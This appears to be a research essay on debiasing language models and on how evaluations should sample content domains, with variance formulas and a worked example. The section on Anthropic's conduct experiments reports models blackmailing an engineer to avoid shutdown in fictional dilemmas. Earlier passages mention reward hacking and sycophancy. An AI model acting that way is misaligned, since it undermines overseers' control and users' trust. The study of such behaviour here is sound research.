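GPT-3.5 had perhaps learned to discount remarks that point to an answer, which would fit the two weakest results. A mistaken argument can lead a model to copy bad reasoning, and changing only the order of the options adds no remark to discount. Discounting such remarks would do little for content effects, because the subject of a syllogism or a gamble is part of the problem and the model can't ignore it.

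Later studies have had mixed results. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash and made it less sycophantic, meaning less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the same kind of training reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but made sycophancy worse. The proposed explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does most reliably, and these models were steadily sycophantic but hacked their rewards in only some answers.

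In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, always putting the hint before the question in training. All four made the models follow such hints less, but the benefit can depend on where the hint appears. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its effect, and one made Llama 3.1 8B follow it more than before training.

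The comparison also shows how a model can look less biased than it is. After one kind of training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions. A model that picks D so often will follow fewer hints that the answer is A, B or C.

### Economics training and professional training

In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,800 economics problems, first with worked solutions to some of them and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on 300 new problems of the same types rose from 48% to 63%. To see whether the training carried over to actual decisions, they had the model play ten games against itself and counted how often it reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own move. That rate rose from 59% to 69%.

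Two of the ten games produced about three quarters of that improvement, and in one game the rate fell from 65% to 50%. The trained model won 56% of its matches against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 49% before training, but it played only ten matches in each of the ten games, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The transfer is useful, but the new task was fairly close to the training, which had also included game theory problems, so the model was applying a theory it had studied to games it had not played.

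Reaching an equilibrium more often is also not obviously an improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who betray each other are in equilibrium, although each would do better if both cooperated. Zhou and colleagues' test counts mutual betrayal as success, though people who want a model to cooperate with them might disagree.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested models on content further from the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions to three games about cooperation, trust and dividing money. One version was trained to maximise its own payoff, and another to balance its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They asked both versions about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such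 a car was lower when family members might be inside, while the moral version's did not depend on who the passengers were.

Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms, with a prompt that encouraged either high prices or competition. The original GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two prompts, and the moral version changed them least. The moral version therefore seems less affected by framing on a task it wasn't trained on, although a model could fairly read either prompt as an instruction about how hard to compete, and changing its prices would then be following the instruction rather than making an error. The training also seems to have transferred a preference about whose payoff counts, which can spread to new subjects without any improvement in reasoning.

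There is little evidence on the effects of training models for professions such as medicine or law. Zhou and colleagues mention models trained for medicine and finance, but they leave to future work whether their own method would have similar effects in medicine or law. A higher score on medical questions doesn't show that a model would make better use of base rates in an insurance case. An informative study would copy the design Lehman and colleagues used with graduate students, fine-tuning separate copies of one model on medicine, law and chemistry, then giving them all the same everyday problems. The chemistry copy would help show how much of any improvement comes from additional training alone.

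### Anthropic's experiments on conduct

Better evidence of far transfer comes from training in how to behave, which concerns values rather than the norms of rationality. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

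Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with a training set about one twenty-eighth that size, in which the assistant advised users facing dilemmas but never faced one itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a good score after such training is weak evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

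The researchers conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. As evidence, they report a 19% rate of misbehaviour when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act). But the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. The advice also drew on many sections of the constitution, so the variety of the examples may have helped.

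Examples of good behaviour can fit more than one general rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Similarly, a model trained on cautious choices about medicine could learn to be cautious about medicine, about everything, or only when patients would suffer from a shortage.

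These results are limited evidence about debiasing. A model can hardly apply a rule against blackmail too widely, because the rule holds in nearly every situation, whereas the right amount of caution in a gamble depends on the facts of the case.

### Variety, a procedure and a cue

People were best at applying what they had learned to new content when they had compared several examples, learned the principle along with the examples, and had some cue to use it. Studies of language models give some support to all three conditions, though few test one condition at a time.

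Varying the training data has the most direct support as a way to make debiasing carry over. When Chua and colleagues worded the training hint in 64 slightly different ways, the model's other biases fell by 37% on average, compared with 20% for a single wording. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat training reduced misbehaviour in tasks where the model could use tools, even though the tools were no help with the training conversations. But variety can also weaken debiasing in some cases. When Gupta and colleagues put the training hints at four different places in the prompt, debiasing also worked for hints at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it became half as effective for hints at the beginning.

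The evidence on teaching a procedure varies with how the model learns it. Bini and colleagues described the right procedure in the prompt, which made no difference. Qiu and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of examples of the results of Bayes' rule, without describing the rule. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) used examples, fine-tuning or guided revision of the model's own answers to teach five procedures that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Bias fell by up to 14.8% on kinds of stereotype that the teaching had not covered. Stereotyping is a different problem from misusing probabilities, but the result suggests that models can apply a taught procedure to new content.

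Few experiments have tested whether models apply a lesson without a cue that it is relevant. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the hotel and shopping tasks looked much like the flight task. In each, the model was given options, made a recommendation and was told whether it was right. That shared layout is a strong cue, a little like the booklet in Fong and colleagues' study, where people read that the law of large numbers would help. Kutasov and colleagues' models had a harder test, because they had learned to give advice in conversation and then had to act on their own. A comparable test for probability would be to train a model on the flight task and then check whether it takes base rates into account when summarising a medical report, without being asked for a probability.

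### Losing sensitivity that was worth keeping

A model can also learn to ignore information it should use. Gupta and colleagues tested this with hints that named the correct answer, on questions the models got wrong without help. All four kinds of consistency training reduced the influence of these helpful hints about as much as that of misleading ones. If the test had included only misleading hints, all of this reduction would have looked like progress.

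The result is partly expected, since the hints were right in only about a fifth of the training questions, so following them would have been a mistake. But hints outside training may be more reliable. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 45% and option C 40%, and a user says the answer is C. If the user is right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the probability of C rises to about 89%. If the user is right only 25% of the time, the remark carries no information and the model should stay with B. A model could learn to distinguish these cases only from examples in which the user's reliability varies and the prompt gives some sign of it.

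Gupta and colleagues tried two changes that made the training answers depend on whether the hint was correct. The models kept more of the benefit of helpful hints but resisted misleading ones less. A more promising approach, from another study they cite, used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the hint was right. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

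Bayesian teaching may have a similar drawback. The program that Qiu and colleagues used as a teacher treated preferences for expensive and cheap flights as equally likely, which was true of the simulated travellers. When real people chose the flights, the untrained models did well from the first round because their background knowledge favoured cheaper flights, which most people prefer. Unlike the trained models, though, they did not learn from later rounds. The trained models also did better than the Bayesian program with real people, so they had probably not lost all of their background knowledge. Still, training a model to treat every preference as equally likely could lead it to ignore background knowledge about real travellers.

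Using consistency training against content effects would carry the same danger. A model trained to treat doses of medicine exactly like tokens could gamble when a clinic has just enough doses for everyone waiting. The training would also need pairs of stories in which the two right answers differ, such as two that differ only in the number of patients. If both stories in every pair had the same right answer, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to ignore the patients.

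## How an evaluation should sample content

Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to recommend flights, then tested it on hotels and shopping. Those two subjects stand in for all the others Gemma was not trained on, and second-hand cars or evening classes might have given quite different results. Every study of content effects has this problem, because researchers can test only a few subjects and usually want to draw conclusions about many.

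### Scenarios are a sample

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. In 1973 Herbert Clark applied a statistical version of this argument to experiments on language. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. An analysis that allows for differences between readers but not between words treats those 40 words as the only ones of interest. As the psychologist Katie Wolsiefer explains, the result should then hold for new people, but only if they read exactly the same words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended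 rate of 5%.

In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny described the same habit throughout social and cognitive psychology. A study of attitudes may use photographs of particular people to represent a whole group, but the analysis seldom accounts for how the choice of photographs affects the results. According to Wells and Windschitl (1999), researchers need several examples of a category whenever its members may differ, as they may in nearly any category of scenario. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extends the complaint to tasks and research sites, and warns that ignoring this variation often leads researchers to sweeping conclusions.

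Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns the idea into a method for planning tests. It treats a score as the sum of contributions from several sources. In an essay exam, for example, a student's mark depends on the student, the essay topic and the marker. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats topics and markers as samples from larger sets. A first study estimates how much each source contributes, and a second uses those estimates to calculate how many topics and markers a future exam would need. For a language model, the sources include the content domain, the particular problem, its wording and chance variation between runs.

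An evaluation doesn't always need to sample a range of subjects. A hospital that will use a model only to summarise X-ray reports doesn't need to know how it handles insurance claims. *Statistical inferences*, a text for linguists, distinguishes narrow inference, which covers only the groups studied, from broad inference, which extends to groups nobody has observed. The conclusion that a model "neglects base rates" is a broad inference, so tests on one subject can't support it.

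### How the choice of questions made people look overconfident

The choice of questions can change whether people appear rational. In experiments on confidence, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. By 1991, many studies had found that people's average confidence was higher than the share of questions they got right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that this resulted from the choice of questions, because quiz writers favor misleading ones. Almost everyone answers incorrectly when asked whether New York or Rome is further north, so that pair is likely to appear in a quiz, while Berlin and Rome is not.

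They therefore defined a population of questions and sampled from it. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and 80 students judged which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
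|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| 300 pairs of randomly drawn cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by the cues people rely on. When only one of two cities had a football team in the top German league, that city was larger in 91% of pairs. Someone who relies on this cue and is 91% confident is well calibrated across all such pairs, but will look overconfident on pairs that an examiner chose because the cue fails. Neither warning half of the students about overconfidence nor offering a prize made a difference, except that some students became more confident.

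The city questions were also easier and all on one subject. To check whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident again. This suggests that the subject didn't make the difference, but it is weaker evidence about cues. When students get only 52.9% of questions right on a scale that starts at 50%, their average confidence can be at most 2.9 points too low but as much as 47 points too high. Questions picked because many students got them wrong will also include some on which the students were unlucky. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that psychologists had paid too little attention to such effects when they concluded that harder questions make people more overconfident.

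Later work also found that representative questions do not remove all overconfidence (Harvey, 1997). The second experiment of Gigerenzer and colleagues had already shown a sign of this. With 97 new students and 21 new cities, overconfidence on representative questions was 1.8 points on the usual scale and 3.7 on a scale from 0% to 100%, compared with 16.4 and 14.4 on selected questions. The 3.7 figure is three times its standard error. The form of the question also matters. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that people whose probability judgements are fairly realistic become extremely overconfident when they have to give a range that probably contains the answer.

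Selection therefore explains most of the overconfidence in this task. But both experiments drew their representative questions from one domain, the sizes of German cities, so they can't show how well calibrated people are about medicine or their own careers.

### Why more items cannot replace more domains

How many domains does a test need? Let the score on item $i$ in domain $d$ be

$$y_{di} = \mu + a_d + b_{di}$$

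where $\mu$ is the model's average over all the domains of interest, $a_d$ is the amount by which domain $d$ differs from that average, and $b_{di}$ is the amount by which the item differs from its domain. Call the standard deviations of the last two $s_{\text{domain}}$ and $s_{\text{item}}$. A test with $C$ domains and $k$ items in each averages $C$ independent values of $a_d$ and $Ck$ of $b_{di}$. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$, so the variance of the mean score is

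$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{s_{\text{domain}}^2}{C} + \frac{s_{\text{item}}^2}{Ck}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy in a domain typically differs from its overall average by 10 percentage points, so $s_{\text{domain}} = 0.10$. Let $s_{\text{item}}$ be 0.50, the most that right-or-wrong scoring allows. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends heavily on how the researchers spread 200 items across domains.

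| Domains | Items in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.047 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.039 |

With one domain, a model whose true average is 70% could easily score 50% or 90%. Writing 2,000 items for that domain instead of 200 would only lower the standard error to 10.1 percentage points. If domains differed by just 2 points, testing one would estimate the average nearly as well as testing forty, but researchers who test only one can't tell how much domains differ.

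Repeated runs and paraphrases shrink neither term, because they add no new items or domains. They reduce only the extra noise from a model answering the same item differently across attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a case in which the items range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance due to items and answers by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If all 200 items come from one domain, unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 0.106 to 0.102.

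Miller also shows that ignoring groups of related questions can make results look more precise than they are. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the questions are not 9,622 separate pieces of evidence. For an Anthropic model, allowing for this made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

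The same correction works for content domains if a test has many of them. With only one domain, Miller's formula gives a standard error close to zero because there are no differences between domains to measure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models by treating both questions and groups of questions as samples. In a comparison of six models, this changed which claims about their ranking the data supported.

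### 2.8 million answers about 220 scenarios

*The Bias is in the Details* reports 2,887,500 responses from 45 models, all based on just 220 template scenarios. Psychologists helped write the templates, between 20 and 40 for each of eight biases. A program filled the blanks in each template in 25 ways, for example by changing the tool whose weight a craftsman wants to estimate, and the researchers presented each result at five levels of detail. They gave the resulting 27,500 prompts to 25 of the models at one randomness setting and to the other 20 at several.

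For four of the biases there were 2,500 prompts but only 20 scenarios. If a model gives the biased answer half the time and all 2,500 answers are independent, the standard error is 1 percentage point. If the model always responds the same way to all 125 versions of a scenario, there are only 20 independent answers, and the standard error is 11 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, and there is no mention of grouping by scenario in the published significance tests.

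The choice of test items can matter more than the choice of models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway the judgements of 12 models, attributes 6.6% of the variance to differences between items and 2.6% to differences between models. Both shares are small because most of the remaining variance was within those groups, but testing many models on a few items would still sample the less important source of variation more thoroughly.

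The comparisons between models in *The Bias is in the Details* are more reliable than its absolute figures. All the models were tested on the same scenarios, so a scenario that is hard for all of them does not affect the difference between any two. The finding that larger models tend to be less biased is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than the finding that models give biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time.

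More versions of a scenario can't correct a fault in its answer key either. In one illustration, a therapist and an electrician are present, one person wears overalls and the other wears dress trousers, and choosing the person in dress trousers as the therapist counts as bias. But clothes are evidence. If 80% of therapists and 20% of electricians dress that way, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

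so the "biased" answer is very probably right. Models had some of their worst scores on this bias, representativeness, and part of the reason may be the scoring. Another illustration counts it as bias to take 100 sure coins over an 80% chance of gaining 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. That is the right choice for someone with 60 coins and logarithmic utility.

### Choosing the domains and matching the problems

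A better design starts with a written description of the uses the result should cover. A company can list the subjects its users ask about, and a public body can start from a list of occupations. Researchers then draw domains from that list at random, or in proportion to how often people use the model for them. No list can include every future use, but readers can see what a written one leaves out.

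Every structure should appear in every domain. Otherwise, a low score on insurance may only mean that the insurance problems had harder numbers. ISOSCI matches structures across two sciences at a time, and the same approach can cover ten or forty subjects. The structures are also a sample, so an evaluation needs many of them. If there are $S$ structures and their difficulty varies with standard deviation $s_{\text{structure}}$, they add $s_{\text{structure}}^2/S$ to the variance of the average score. Writing forty stories about one gamble doesn't reduce this term, because $S$ is still 1, and the evaluation still mostly tests that gamble.

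Each structure also needs an abstract version, some everyday versions and some professional ones. The abstract version shows whether a model can carry out the procedure when there is no distracting content. Mikaelson and colleagues used plain gambles over dollars and tokens as a baseline for measuring the effect of a story. Professional versions matter because a model may recognise a problem worded like a textbook and miss it when it is worded like a claims report, much as expert poker players did worse in games that didn't look like poker.

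Experts in each domain should solve the problems before any model does, and list the facts that would change their answers. A cardiologist might notice that a 5% risk means something different for a patient who already takes a certain drug. This catches many faults, but not all. Two experts audited 50 of the candidate pairs that Abdaljalil and colleagues had collected for ISOSCI. They gave the same ratings 84% of the time, and a pair with a wrong answer about salt solutions still reached the final set.

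An evaluation should vary the stakes within each domain. In most tests the medical problems are about life and death and the games are about tokens, so a difference in results could come from the stakes rather than the subject. Stakes affect some models' caution even in plain gambles about money. A test can separate the effects of subject and stakes by including a trivial medical choice, such as which brand of plaster to buy, and a game with someone's savings at risk.

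Most of the problems should be new, because models may recognise famous ones. A few famous problems are still worth including for comparison. If a model does much better on the disease problem than on a new problem with the same structure, a likely explanation is that it recognised the disease problem.

A few paraphrases and repeated runs are enough to measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if it gives the same answer despite these small changes, and distinguish this from consistency across different contexts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires paraphrases to keep the same task, content and answer format, since otherwise they may measure something else. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats altered prompts as versions of one item and separates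 their effect from the variation between items and between runs.

If another model grades the answers, one grader may favour a particular system whatever the question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding graders reduces this error, not adding items. It also runs each item three times, because one run is not enough to tell a real interaction between system, item and grader from noise.

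### Holding out whole domains

A test of debiasing has to keep some subjects entirely out of the training data. Researchers often split their items at random into training and test sets. If both sets cover the same subjects, as in the steering experiment on syllogisms, even a model that had learned to be careful only about those subjects would pass.

Researchers should choose the held-out domains before training and hide them from the people who design the fix. Someone who tries six versions of a prompt and keeps the one that does best on insurance has in effect trained on insurance. Some held-out domains should be similar to the training content and others very different, so that the results show how far the benefit extends. If training takes little compute, researchers can repeat it and leave out a different domain each time. With eight domains, this takes eight rounds of training, and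 each domain serves once as new content.

An evaluation should report the mean, the spread between domains, and the score for the worst domain. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon3 10B have almost the same average resistance to bias, 0.572 and 0.578. But Gemma's scores for individual biases range from 0.158 for framing to 0.990 for confirmation bias, while Falcon's range from 0.446 to 0.832. The averages would badly mislead someone who needs a model to compare two surgeons' success rates.

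### An example from plan to result

Suppose a company wants to know whether training its assistant on medical tests would help the assistant use base rates in other subjects. The population is every subject on which users ask what an alarm or a positive result means. The researchers list 60 such subjects (all numbers in this example are invented), set medicine aside for training, and draw four everyday and four professional subjects at random from the rest.

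Each structure consists of three numbers, which are the base rate, the share of real cases that trigger the alarm, and the share of other cases that trigger it. With 5%, 90% and 10%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real as 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The researchers write 20 sets of numbers and use all of them in every domain, which makes 160 problems. They add 20 abstract problems about objects of type X. Half the problems in each domain have trivial consequences and half have serious ones, though this should not affect the answers because every question asks for a probability. An expert in each domain checks the wording. An answer counts as right if it is within two percentage points of the correct one.

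| Held-out domain | Before training | After training | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Guard dogs | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Smoke alarms | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Rain forecasts | 55% | 75% | 20 |
| Factory inspection | 65% | 90% | 25 |
| Bank fraud | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Airport screening | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| Plagiarism checks | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Mean | 55% | 75% | 20 |

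On new medical problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 95%, twice the gain in other subjects. A test on medicine alone would therefore have overstated the benefit for those subjects.

The standard deviation of the eight gains is 11.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 11.3/√8, or 4.0. With only eight domains, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 10.5 to 29.5 points. The training almost certainly helps in the average domain, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. For accuracy after training, the standard error is 5.3 points, whereas the formula for 160 independent answers would give 3.4.

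The worst of eight domains will look bad partly by chance, so the low score for plagiarism checks should be interpreted with care. If the true accuracy were 75% everywhere, at least one domain would score 45% or lower only about 3% of the time, so something is probably wrong with that domain. Accuracy on the abstract problems rose from 70% to 95%, so the model can do the calculation. Perhaps it treats "flagged" as "found guilty". The researchers should write new plagiarism problems and examine the model's answers.

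The stakes of a problem made little difference to accuracy. After training, it was 77.5% on problems with trivial consequences and 72.5% on problems with serious ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The company could then report that training on medical tests raised accuracy in new subjects by 20 points on average (95% interval 10.5 to 29.5), with gains ranging from 0 on plagiarism checks to 30 points. True accuracy seems to vary by about 12 points between domains, after subtracting the noise from having only 20 items in each. In the next test, using 16 domains with 10 items each would lower the standard error from 5.3 points to 4.4 with the same total number of items.

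### Representative or adversarial questions

A random sample of real uses shows how often a model goes wrong in practice, but it may contain few of the cases that reveal why. Most valid arguments that people meet have believable conclusions, so a model that judged every argument by whether its conclusion was believable could do well on a representative sample. Koriat (2018) describes a similar problem in research on people, where a sample that reflects reality can still mislead because reality may be biased on the point under study.

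Adversarial sampling means looking for cases that are likely to make a model fail. It finds rare and dangerous errors, but the failure rate among these cases doesn't measure how common such errors are. It can also be unfair to the model that researchers used to find the cases. They collect that model's failures, including some chance failures on cases it would get right on a second attempt, but don't collect a rival's failures.

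A crossed design can serve both purposes if the researchers know roughly how common each type of case is. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its average accuracy on syllogisms was 99.0% if logic and believability agreed and 64.2% if they conflicted. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is about 82%. If the two agreed in 90% of the arguments that users actually sent, it would be

$$0.9 \times 99.0 + 0.1 \times 64.2 \approx 95.5\%$$

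Both figures are correct. The second shows what a user can expect, while the first makes it much easier to see that believability affects the answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues could say the same of their two sets of questions. It is a mistake to report a result from selected questions as if it were the rate in ordinary life.

### Scenarios written by models

Writing scenarios for forty domains by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers will want models to write them. *The Bias is in the Details* avoided model-written scenarios, so each template had to supply 125 prompts. A model can write thousands of stories in an afternoon, but it may reuse the same few plots with new names, in which case the number of stories overstates the amount of evidence.

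The writer of the test problems may also share blind spots with the models under test. Abdaljalil and colleagues excluded all Anthropic models from their comparison because Claude had written the partner problems. Claude was also one of the three judges. Without its vote, the panel would have rejected only 1 of the 144 pairs, so any leniency on its part probably had little effect. But removing one vote can't reveal faults that all three judges overlook.

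It is sensible to use several models as writers, because if one writer's style suits one system, more stories from that writer will not correct for that. The same reasoning applies to using several graders. People should still choose the domains and check the answers. A smaller set of stories written entirely by people would show whether the ranking of models depends on who wrote the stories.

### Scoring differences that are warranted

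When the right answer differs between domains, as it can for the clinic's doses and the player's tokens, researchers should score each choice against the right answer for its own story. They should calculate the spread between domains from those scores rather than from how often the model gambled.

Many choices have no single right answer, because the story doesn't settle how much each outcome is worth, but an evaluation can still compare a model's choices across pairs of stories. In some pairs, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the medicine's packaging, and the choice should stay the same. In others, a relevant fact changes, such as the number of patients, and the choice should move in a direction that experts have written down beforehand. The evaluation should report the two scores separately, because a model that ignores the story will score perfectly on the first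 kind of pair and fail the second, while one that reacts to every detail may do the reverse.

Experts will sometimes disagree about the direction. One pension trustee may think that a duty to retirees calls for more caution than the numbers alone justify, and another may think that the numbers already reflect that duty. The researchers can then leave that pair out of the error rate and report how far the model's and each expert's certainty equivalents moved.
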